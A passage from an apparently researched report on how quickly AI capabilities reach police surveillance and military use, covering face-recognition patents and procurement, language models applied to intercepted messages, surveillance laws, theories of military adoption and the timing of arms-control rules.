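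The largest patent study is *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a preprint published in Nature in 2025. It covers more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. It counted a patent as surveillance-related if it contained certain indicator words. Six researchers also read 100 papers and 100 of the patents line by line, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to the press release on Nature Asia (2025).

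The preprint's main result is that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Both the number of papers cited in patents and the share of those cited in surveillance patents grew. Of the papers from the 1990s, 664 were later cited in patents of any kind, and half of those were cited in surveillance patents. For the 2010s, the figures are 2,327 papers and 79%.

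664 × 0.50 ≈ 330 papers
2,327 × 0.79 ≈ 1,840 papers

The ratio is about 5.5, mostly because the number of papers that led to any patent grew 3.5-fold. The rest comes from the higher share linked to surveillance.

A fivefold rise in volume doesn't show how quickly patents followed papers, because the rise would be the same whether every patent came one year after its paper or ten. To measure the lag, someone would have to find the time from each paper to the first surveillance patent that cites it, then add the time from that patent to a police force using a product. Even that could mislead, because police sometimes use a product before its maker applies for a patent. Clearview's application for a patent on its search method, described in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, dates from August 2020, when police had been using the product for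 well over a year.

The preprint also defines surveillance broadly, as any gathering of data that can be connected to other people, which includes a great deal of harmless software. In a study of papers from 2015 to 2019, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted only algorithms that could be used to watch individuals or groups. It warned that only a small part of computer vision may be relevant to any particular concern. Kalluri and colleagues make a good case that computer vision researchers study people far more than the field's own descriptions suggest, but their case about how much of that work reaches the police is weaker.

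Contracts come closer to use. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that work on face recognition, and found 28,023 contracts from police and other security bodies. From a database of news reports they took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then tested whether a prefecture, an administrative area the size of a large city and its surroundings, bought more after unrest:

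purchases in the next quarter = *β* × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes nationwide changes over time. *β* was about 0.20, with purchases and unrest both measured in standard deviations. An increase of 18 incidents in one quarter went with roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next, compared with the 1.7 that the average prefecture signed. Purchases rose only slightly in the quarters before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

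Growing cities might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether people gather there too, but it should not directly affect what the police buy three months later. When they estimated *β* using only the unrest that the weather helped to explain, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference.

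They also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more of the technology. An additional standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by half or more where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect. The estimate for face recognition alone is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, so the result for software and cameras together is more convincing.

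The one-quarter interval is the most important figure for the lag. It is measured from unrest rather than from the date a capability appeared, and it shows that once a product exists, a police force can order it within about three months of wanting it. But the figures count contracts rather than searches, and some firms on the list, such as the camera maker Hikvision, sell much besides face recognition.

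The study also found that in the two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, a company brought out about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Police purchases therefore become entrenched, because restricting them would hurt an industry whose other business grew out of them.

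### Language models and intercepted messages

Older software could search intercepted speech and text for a word or phone number, while a language model can summarise a month of someone's messages or answer questions about them. Surveillance agencies and their suppliers began work on such tools soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but there is little public evidence of routine use.

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. Work sped up after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, so the programme started within about a year of ChatGPT's release. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had since used it. Training a model on intercepted conversations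 takes longer than buying one, but a commercial model would have had little training in the spoken Arabic used in the calls.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which gave Chinese police a free model to start from. Military hospitals had it within two months. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed DeepSeek by early March, for tasks such as answering residents' questions and helping businesses fill in forms. Thome found no evidence at that point that the state was using DeepSeek for surveillance, but she thought it highly likely to follow.

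By October 2025, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau) had reported police trials in which DeepSeek combined case files, wrote incident reports and advised officers on the street. Cheung and Lau describe most of these uses as pilots and say that police mainly used the model to draft documents. They also write that police are building DeepSeek into video surveillance to analyse faces and crowds, citing articles in Chinese policing and security-industry journals, which tend to mix what a system does with what it might do. On this evidence, police first fielded DeepSeek within nine months of R1's release but were not yet using it routinely for surveillance.

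Clearview has gone less far with its own attempt, a prototype called InquiryIQ that takes the result of a face search and browses the web by itself, compiling addresses, employers and possible associates. Until now, officers have had to follow the links from a search by hand, which limits how many people each officer can investigate. Clearview told WIRED that no police force had used the tool and that it did not plan to release it in its current form.

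In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and correct code for a tool that monitored Western social media for calls to protest. The users claimed to be sending its findings to Chinese security services, and the tool seemed to run on open-weight models. That October OpenAI described a user who had asked for help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs with police records. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system.

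A request to a chatbot shows that somebody had a plan or wanted to sell one, and at most it marks the start of a programme. The reports also cover only people careless enough to use a service that an American company monitors. They omit any agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### The laws on the same time line

| Event | Date | Time since June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy act | 2008 | –6 years |
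| Software nearly matches people on photo pairs (capability date) | June 2014 | – |
| First procurement notices for the Xinjiang platform | August 2016 | 2 years |
| Xinjiang platform in regular use in Kashgar | by February 2018 | under 4 years |
| San Francisco bans city use of face recognition | May 2019 | 5 years |
| About 1,800 US public bodies have used or tested Clearview | February 2020 | 5½ years |
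| EU limits on live face recognition apply | February 2025 | 10½ years |
| China's face-recognition rules take effect | June 2025 | 11 years |

Only the Illinois act came before the capability date, and it was not a response to deep learning. Legislators passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and its customers did not know who would end up with their prints. Under the act, a private company must tell people in writing before it collects their fingerprints, iris scans or face geometry, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

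The drafters knew that a person can change a stolen password but not a face. They wrote the rule to cover the data, whatever software might later process it, so they did not need to foresee neural networks.

### What the Illinois act achieved

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, had little effect for its first seven years. In 2015 Illinois users sued Facebook, whose software suggested names for the faces in their photographs. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled, in a case about fingerprints at an amusement park, that people could sue over a violation without proving any further injury. Facebook settled for $650 million. In November 2021, seven years after its researchers built DeepFace, the company shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete the face records of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so nobody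 can say how much the Illinois law influenced the decision, but the settlement had shown how much the feature could cost.

Clearview was a harder opponent because its business was collecting faces without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2020 under the Illinois act. According to *Clearview AI*, the company agreed in a May 2022 settlement to stop selling its database, by then 20 billion photographs, to private individuals and businesses. It also agreed to keep Illinois police off the service for five years.

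That second promise went beyond the statute. The act applies to private entities, which it defines to exclude state and local government, and it exempts contractors while they work for those agencies. An Illinois police force could therefore collect faces without consent, and a company could help it do so. The earliest American law thus left out the users of most concern here, and the settlement under it left Clearview with government as its main market. The IRS and the Border Patrol were among its customers or prospective customers in 2026.

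Even the rules for companies were later weakened. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that each scan was a separate violation. One restaurant chain estimated that the ruling exposed it to damages of up to $17 billion for checking employees' fingerprints. By then many employers depended on fingerprint time clocks. The next year the legislature changed the law to count repeated scans of one person as a single violation. Employers won a smaller penalty but still had to obtain consent.

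### City bans and voluntary pauses

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. Researchers had shown the year before that commercial programs made more mistakes with the faces of darker-skinned women, which gave legislators a reason to act. San Francisco's police were not yet relying on the newer software, so the city had little to dismantle.

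Within months, San Francisco had to change its ban because city employees carried iPhones that unlock by recognising a face. It amended the ordinance in December 2019 to allow them. A city also has no power over federal agents or the police of neighbouring towns, and the Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New York has no ban, but a police investigator there got around the department's own policy by having a fire department official run a Clearview search on a pro-Palestinian demonstrator, which a judge found to be a clear breach. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 and relaxed it in 2022, when its leaders were worried about violent crime.

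Federal agencies mostly relied on promises, which were easier to drop than laws. In May 2024 IRS officials told GAO that their criminal investigators had no plans to use outside face-recognition services, and GAO closed its recommendation that the agency assess the risks. Less than two years later the IRS bought access to Clearview, one such service. The Department of the Interior had recommended a moratorium until it finished its own rules. By January 2026 its Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview in investigations, and Biometric Update found no public record of when or why the moratorium had stopped applying.

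European regulators used a general law instead. Data protection authorities in Italy, France and the United Kingdom fined Clearview and told it to delete their residents' photographs. Enforcement has been slow. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company was still fighting its 2022 British fine in October 2026. Clearview argued that its software does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

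### Limits on live recognition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to limit police use of face recognition. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

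An exception applies only in a country that has passed a law permitting it. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police may begin at once and apply within 24 hours. The act also bans collecting faces from the internet or camera footage to build a database, which is Clearview's method.

The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on keeping them. Searching recorded video remains legal under separate conditions, although it can reveal who attended a protest just as well. The act does not cover uses purely for national security.

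Timing partly explains why a near-ban was possible. When the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, nearly seven years after the capability date, several European police forces had already tried live recognition and wanted to keep the option, but they did not yet depend on it. In London, outside the Union, the Metropolitan Police later made it routine. The force reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with about 960 arrests and ten false alerts.

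### China's rules and the American bills

China's Cyberspace Administration and its Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued rules on face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. A business must have a specific need for face recognition and may not make it the only way to verify identity if another method would work. Organisations that hold face data on 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities. Face recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs.

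These are real protections against landlords, shops and hotels, but they do little to restrain the police, who can treat almost any camera as necessary for public security. They also came at least seven years after police use had become routine. Chinese police need no court order for surveillance, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2018, so nobody outside the force can refuse them.

Two US bills introduced in 2026 would limit federal surveillance. Senator Ed Markey and others introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act in February, after immigration agents had begun using a phone app to identify people on the street. The bill would ban immigration and border agencies from using face recognition at all. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It came soon after the Pentagon broke with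 Anthropic, which had refused to let Claude be used for that purpose.

The second bill has the harder task, because existing law mostly regulates how agencies collect information. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently, much of that material was of limited use because nobody had time to read it. Language models remove that limit without any new collection. A rule on analysis would therefore cover something that warrants do not. But as introduced, Slotkin's bill applies only to the Department of Defense, so it would not cover the FBI, the IRS or local police who bought the same records.

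## What makes a lag long or short, and whether lags are shrinking

Chinese police took about half as long to make face recognition routine as the US military took to do the same with image recognition in targeting. Both used the same kind of software, so most of the difference must come from what each buyer had to pay for and change. Political scientists studied how such costs and changes affect the adoption of ships, radios and bombs long before they studied AI.

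### Money and organisational change

According to adoption-capacity theory, an innovation spreads quickly among military forces when using it at scale requires little money and little organisational change, and slowly or hardly at all when it requires a lot of both. Horowitz first developed the theory in a book on older innovations, and *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarises that book. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies the theory to AI.

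Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group must find people willing to die and accept the loss of trained members. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which already had methods that worked, never adopted it, but al-Qaeda did. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Most navies relied on the United States for protection or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead of building their own.

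The Royal Navy built the first aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, found its best use as a floating airfield. Even when that use was obvious, it was hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and by 2018 China was only beginning to do it well after two decades of practice.

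The theory can predict a lag only if somebody can measure an organisation's readiness before it tries to change. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international relations, object that Horowitz judged a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, and think its size would be a better guide. Horowitz concedes that explanations based on military culture have a similar problem, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

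He expected Project Maven to be easy to adopt, because AI software that watches drone footage takes nothing away from the highest-status officers. He expected swarms of cheap drones to be much harder to adopt, because they threaten the position of the fighter pilots who dominate the US Air Force. He blamed the same kind of resistance for the military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

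Maven's later history only partly supports his theory, because the software reached its first users quickly but saved little time until headquarters changed how they worked. The US Army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones fits the theory better, since the Army kept the helicopter crews in charge and never got the benefit. Police face recognition also fits well, since the software was cheap and changed little about police work.

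### Electricity as a guide

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) places AI with a different set of precedents, general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits when people change other things to suit it. Economists usually give the steam engine, electricity and the computer as examples. The paper argues that these technologies affect armed forces broadly but late, and that countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most.

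The delay comes from having to reorganize around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. Replacing a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the whole plant. Industry first used dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

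Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have started in 1899 but took about 15 years to make radio part of its operations, because captains used to being in command at sea did not want orders from the shore. Submarines spread faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. A submarine had one main job, and a navy could add it without reorganising its other ships.

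People at the time also misjudged what electricity would do. Popular writers expected death rays. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer credited with more than 130 inventions, said in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timeline as electricity, its most important military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s, roughly four decades after the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s. In a footnote, they allow that adoption may be speeding up and cite evidence that the wait for large productivity gains from such technologies has shortened.

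Forty years is a rough guide at best. It comes from one case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and the starting date is loose. For example, they pair the electric firing of guns with a motor invented in 1886, although the Royal Navy had introduced electric firing in the early 1870s. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because an AI agent can write some of the code that connects it to older systems, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The Pentagon's trial of agents that draft security paperwork is a small example of AI helping with its own adoption. Agents can do much less to overcome resistance from people, such as a captain who fears losing authority.

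Horowitz also compares AI to electricity, but he draws a different conclusion about who will benefit. In one of his scenarios, AI spreads quickly to armed forces around the world because companies develop it for civilian customers, so the first countries to use it soon lose their lead. He thinks AI would spread more slowly if computing stayed expensive or if the most useful military methods came from military laboratories.

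Ding and Dafoe use the Russian military of 1914 as an example of how a shortage of skilled people can slow the adoption of a technology. Russia had some excellent military electricians, but they were a small group in a country with little electrical industry. At the Battle of Tannenberg, German forces read detailed Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to protect their messages, and the Germans captured 100,000 men. Russia's best submarines still matched foreign ones, because a small group of specialists could run them, whereas electrification needed skilled people throughout the force.

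The disagreement depends partly on what counts as adoption. Ding and Dafoe say an army with a single dynamo has not adopted electricity. A Chinese military hospital downloading DeepSeek is good evidence for the rapid spread that Horowitz describes, but by Ding and Dafoe's standard it is closer to owning one dynamo than to adopting electricity. An army with few programmers might field a free model within weeks but take many years to come to rely on it, so both accounts could be right about such an army.

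### Eight barriers, in peace and war

Steckler's eight barriers explain in more detail the delays inside one large force, the US military. He uses autonomous drones as his example, then considers how far each barrier applies to software. The last column below concerns a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

| Barrier | Software | Machines | In a total war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Invented answers, poor data | Weight, power, weather, deception | Ease, but the hardest remain |
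| Cultural inertia | Depends on the task | Strong where old platforms lose status | Fades after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Strong | Strong | Mostly fall away |
| Political obstacles | Staff protests, disputes over data centres | Local jobs, campaigns against "killer robots" | Fall first |
| Industrial challenges | Computing capacity | Parts, factories, wages | Partly remain |
| Testing and evaluation | Cheaper, but hard to design | Slow and costly | Speed up |
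| Integration | Strong | Strong | Remains |
| Oversight | Light unless it affects the use of force | Tight for armed systems | Loosens but remains |

The industrial barrier affects machines most. Austin Gray, of the unmanned-ship company Blue Water Autonomy, told Steckler that shipbuilders now compete with data-centre developers for engines, because Caterpillar builds the same engines for both. Software needs no such parts, but it needs computers. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, which Congress had not approved when Steckler wrote in August 2026.

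Politics can delay either kind of technology. The US Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk reconnaissance drone and spend the money on one better able to withstand jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly blocked the retirement because they were not satisfied with the replacement plans.

Machines take the longest to test. The US Army's THAAD missile-defence system got its first contract in 1992, began tests in 1995 and reached troops in 2008. The manufacturer blamed the system's early failures partly on rushed development. Software costs less to test than machines, but it is harder to design a software test that resembles war.

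In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main weapons-testing office, by nearly 74% according to Steckler and by about half according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Both accounts warn that less testing may lead to less use. Soldiers avoid equipment they don't trust, so a force can save months on approval and then lose them because units don't use the new tool. In 2024, during fighting with Houthi forces from Yemen, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI software update that was ready to install because of doubts about using it in combat.

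Oversight is the barrier that depends least on technology. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The wait grew because the rules and the kind of war had changed. Using a chatbot to draft a supply request doesn't require this kind of permission.

Total war removes waits for permission more easily than other delays. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. That makes sense for cheap, disposable drones but not for fighter jets.

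Crews take a long time to train. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first arrived in August 2024, and pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently. A limited war removes even fewer barriers than a total war. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for mine-resistant vehicles after urgent requests for them. A total war would therefore probably shorten the lag for software more than for machines, because fewer steps remain for software once officials approve it.

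### Companies, free models and rivals

One of the strongest outside influences on a military's lag is whether civilian customers also want the technology. Companies built dense railway networks in the 19th century to move goods, and armies then used them to move troops. Stealth technology, by contrast, has only military uses, and few countries have mastered it. With AI, companies pay for most of the research, and militaries start from a finished product. Horowitz adds that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Commercial origin therefore saves more time before first fielding than after it, because products designed for office workers are not designed for classified networks or jammed radios.

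Users of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 also need no contract, and the supplier cannot refuse them, though they still have to adapt the software to their own work.

Suppliers' refusals have delayed military use of AI less than the publicity around them might suggest. Google's withdrawal did not stop Project Maven. After the dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In June a presidential memorandum ordered the government to end contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology. A refusal can still be disruptive where one supplier's model is already part of many systems. But delaying the military use of AI as a whole would require most of the leading companies to refuse at once, and forces would still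 have the open-weight models.

A rival's success with a weapon can persuade a force to adopt it. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainian officers at first dismissed small FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as too crude, but relented after Russia gained an early advantage. A proven Iranian design likewise helped the American LUCAS drone reach combat quickly. But imitation can also preserve old habits. Horowitz cites research on the Irish Army after independence that found weaker forces often copy the structure of stronger ones even when it does not suit them. A small air force that models itself on the American one may want a few expensive jets and be slow to consider drone swarms.

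### The twelve-year average

GAO's July 2026 average of more than 12 years seems to contradict any claim of rapid adoption. Of the 75 major programmes GAO examined, 43 had reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take an average of 149 months. The other 15 had either no reported date or a classified one.

(43 × 132 + 17 × 149) ÷ 60 ≈ 137 months, or about 11.4 years

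The "over 12 years" therefore appears to describe what the unfinished programmes expect, and the finished ones took about 11 years.

These figures describe submarines, aircraft, missiles and satellites. A programme normally counts as major if its estimated cost exceeds $1 billion for research and development or $4.5 billion for procurement. GAO left out programmes that use the Pentagon's separate software acquisition route, and it covers information technology in another report.

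The average is also a poor guide to software bought as a service, where the customer pays for access to a program that the supplier runs and updates. The supplier has already designed and built the program, often for other customers, so the years of development that make up most of GAO's interval come before the military programme starts. The software needs no production line, and adding users costs little. Because the product changes every few months, no single date marks the arrival of the capability.

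Software can still take as long to deliver as a warship if a force buys it the same way. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not acting on users' comments and that unresolved problems were piling up. Hardware can also arrive faster than average. The F-15EX fighter began its rapid-fielding programme with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

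### Where the time goes

A lag can be split into five parts. Technical fit means making an AI capability work with the force's own data and equipment. Access means getting the capability through a contract or download, or getting the components it needs. Approval covers security authorization and testing. Integration means connecting the tool to other systems and changing staff training and procedures. Scale is the spread from the first units to the rest. The parts overlap, and a failure in one can send a project back to another.

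Under Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon has been modernising the operations centres that gather information for commanders around the world. According to *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), the programme produced a first usable version of its software in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. Operators worked directly with programmers and changed their procedures along with the software, so technical fit and integration, rather than global deployment, probably took most of the two years.

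Plumb used to run the office that led this work, so the account may be favourable. The 18 months also start when the programme was already facing heavy criticism, so the whole effort took longer. Plumb and Horowitz present CJADC2 as an exception to a "scaling trap" at the Pentagon, in which trials produce impressive results but never spread.

Getting other software approved can take as long as building the first version of CJADC2 did. A single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and none of the Pentagon decision-makers in a mid-2026 survey reported one in under six months. Getting a security clearance for a new engineer takes most of a year. Accrediting one of the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex. Reviewers assess one fixed version of a program, but companies replace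 their models every few months. At the pace METR measured, after a wait of 12 to 18 months, the best models will be able to complete tasks 10 to 32 times as long as the waiting model can.

Approval is therefore often the longest wait before a commercial model is first fielded, and integration becomes the longest wait afterwards. The seven months the Pentagon took to replace Claude are close to a measure of approval and integration alone, because another supplier was available immediately.

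The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy wanted for reconnaissance and targeting, is a good comparison because its development started quickly. Commanders submitted an urgent request in 2011, Northrop Grumman had a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew a year later. The Navy then spent six years on further development and operational and safety tests before clearing it for use in 2019. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

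Testing and correction took six of the eight years between the request and clearance. The Navy was also still developing the helicopter in those years, so some of that time counts as technical fit. Testing and technical fit are hard to separate in a machine because each fault found in testing can require new parts and more tests, whereas a programmer can often correct software in days. The Fire Scout never reached the last part, scale.

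### Have years become months?

Kreps thinks the gap between what is technically possible and what armed forces have absorbed has shrunk from years to months. Her recent examples include India's air-defence network Akashteer, deployed in 2024 before the army had finished writing its procedures, and the AI-assisted drone coordination in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, which went from prototype to battle within one campaign. Both examples concern the time to first fielding.

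Kreps measures her older examples to a later stage, routine use. She says that laser-guided bombs in the Vietnam era spent years in trials or minor roles "before becoming central to operations". But American aircraft first dropped them in combat in 1968. Measured from programme start to first fielding, the lag was about three years for the bomb and eight months for Maven. That is a real reduction, but part of it comes from comparing a bomb with software. After first fielding, Maven also spent years in minor roles.

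The table uses the same two kinds of dates for old and new cases. For radio, the starting date is 1897, when Guglielmo Marconi gave the first public demonstrations at a useful level.

| Ability and user | Capability date | To first fielding | To routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, Royal Navy | 1897 | 3 years | About 17 years |
| Image recognition, US targeting | 2012 | 5 years | Over 12 years |
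| Face recognition, Chinese police | 2014 | About 3 years | About 4 years |
| Language models, US military | 2022 | 18 months | Unfinished after 4 years |

The time to first fielding has not fallen steadily over the century. Language models have the shortest lag, but if their capability is dated from GPT-3's release in 2020, the lag becomes four years, close to Maven's five. If radio is dated from Hertz's experiment in 1888, its lags grow to 12 and 26 years, which makes the fall in lags since then look much larger. The choice of starting dates can therefore make lags appear to be shrinking or not.

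Comparing the first four years of the two recent American cases gives firmer evidence. Four years after AlexNet, the Pentagon had no programme for image recognition. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, most of the department had access to language models, and staff had used them in a war. The early stages have clearly become faster for this kind of software. This is partly because a chatbot is useful to a clerk on the first day, whereas image recognition needed months of preparation before it could help a drone analyst. The trend is the opposite for the most expensive weapons, for which GAO's average rose in 2026.

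Routine use is harder to judge. If drafting and searching count as routine use, language models may already have reached it in under four years, about a third of the time Maven took. If routine use means many units relying on the models to analyse intelligence and plan ordinary operations, the public evidence does not yet show that they have reached it.

Ding and Dafoe measure a later stage, when a technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. They place that stage in the Second World War for electricity and forecast it for the 2050s for AI, which is compatible with new AI capabilities first being fielded within months. The Royal Navy had radio at sea within three years of Marconi's demonstrations, but air forces were still being fitted with it four decades later. Kreps also says that doctrine, training and oversight are falling behind deployment. It is an open question whether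 those later stages are becoming shorter too.

User counts cannot show whether lags are shrinking. An armed force could record when it applied for and received each authorization, and keep the same four dates for every AI project, including the ones it abandons. It could sample orders and intelligence reports to find out what share staff now prepare with a model. It could also test reliance directly by switching the model off during an exercise and measuring how much slower or worse the work becomes.

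Ding and Dafoe's evidence on electricity suggests ways to measure deeper change. Britain founded a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers in 1942, and it had 158,000 members by May 1945. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship. The equivalent measures for AI would be the number of specialists in ordinary units, their chances of promotion, and software's share of a new weapon's price. If those numbers reach similar levels by the mid-2030s, the forecast of the 2050s is too late. If they barely change while millions of people log in to chatbots, the shorter lag applies mainly to access.

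## The argument that rules are easiest before adoption

Routine use of software has mostly taken years, even when the first users had it within months. Campaigners against autonomous weapons and some diplomats who negotiate over them want governments to make rules during those years because they expect agreement to be much harder afterwards.

This argument draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While governments can still control a technology, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, and once they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

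According to Croy, Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, and he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should regulate early. An army following his advice might choose a recognition module that a unit can remove over a system that every headquarters depends on. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted public scrutiny of a technology to continue after it had become entrenched.

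Advocates of early weapons rules have taken up Collingridge's warning about cost more than his warning about ignorance. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on a blog that the International Committee of the Red Cross hosts, makes this criticism while agreeing that early rules offer the best chance of control. The advocates' argument has four steps:

1. New uses follow new capabilities after a delay.
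2. During the delay, few budgets and habits depend on the use.
3. States give up more readily what they do not yet rely on.
4. So states should make rules during the delay.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that drafters know enough to write a useful rule and that each state can tell whether the others are following it.

### The length of the delay

The delay between an advance in AI and its military or surveillance use could be measured to first fielding or to routine use. *Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, a 2020 University of Oxford seminar notice, distinguishes three periods in which rules can come: before any use in battle, while a weapon is new and in limited use, and after wide and sustained use. First fielding and routine use roughly mark the boundaries between these periods.

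Image recognition took five years to reach its first US military users, and language models took 18 months. Diplomats rarely work that fast. States agreed to ban blinding lasers only after almost a decade of efforts, and the European Union took nearly four years to bring its proposed rule on live face recognition into force.

A treaty negotiated from scratch will therefore seldom be ready before the first use of a new AI capability, but it could be ready before routine use. Limited use also gives drafters evidence. For example, nobody in 2016 could have known that Maven's first detections would be wrong more than half the time.

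It is too late to regulate autonomous weapons in general before their first use, because the Phalanx gun entered service decades ago. A rule on drones that search for vehicles or people by themselves could still come before such drones are in routine use.

### Commitments before use

Project Maven's spending supports the claim that early commitments are small. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for Maven is more than thirty times what the project cost in 2017, although the request also covers a companion platform.

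A military can still become committed to a weapon it does not yet have. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's view that competition, including between states, narrows the options people consider. Once rivals all imagine the same future, they try to reach it first and stop looking for alternatives.

Collingridge saw a similar trap in energy planning and called it the hedging circle. Planners forecast high demand to be safe and build the power stations, and consumers then use the extra supply, so the forecast comes true. Two armies can do something similar if each expects the other to field autonomous drones and builds its own just in case. Each then confirms the other's forecast before either has used a drone.

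Civilian use also creates commitments. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit a costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Many soldiers probably used chatbots at home before GenAI.mil opened, so they may already have formed habits around language models by then.

### What states will give up

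Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, studied attempts to restrict weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs. His *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) identifies six traits that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon. The last column of the table below applies these traits to drones that find their own targets.

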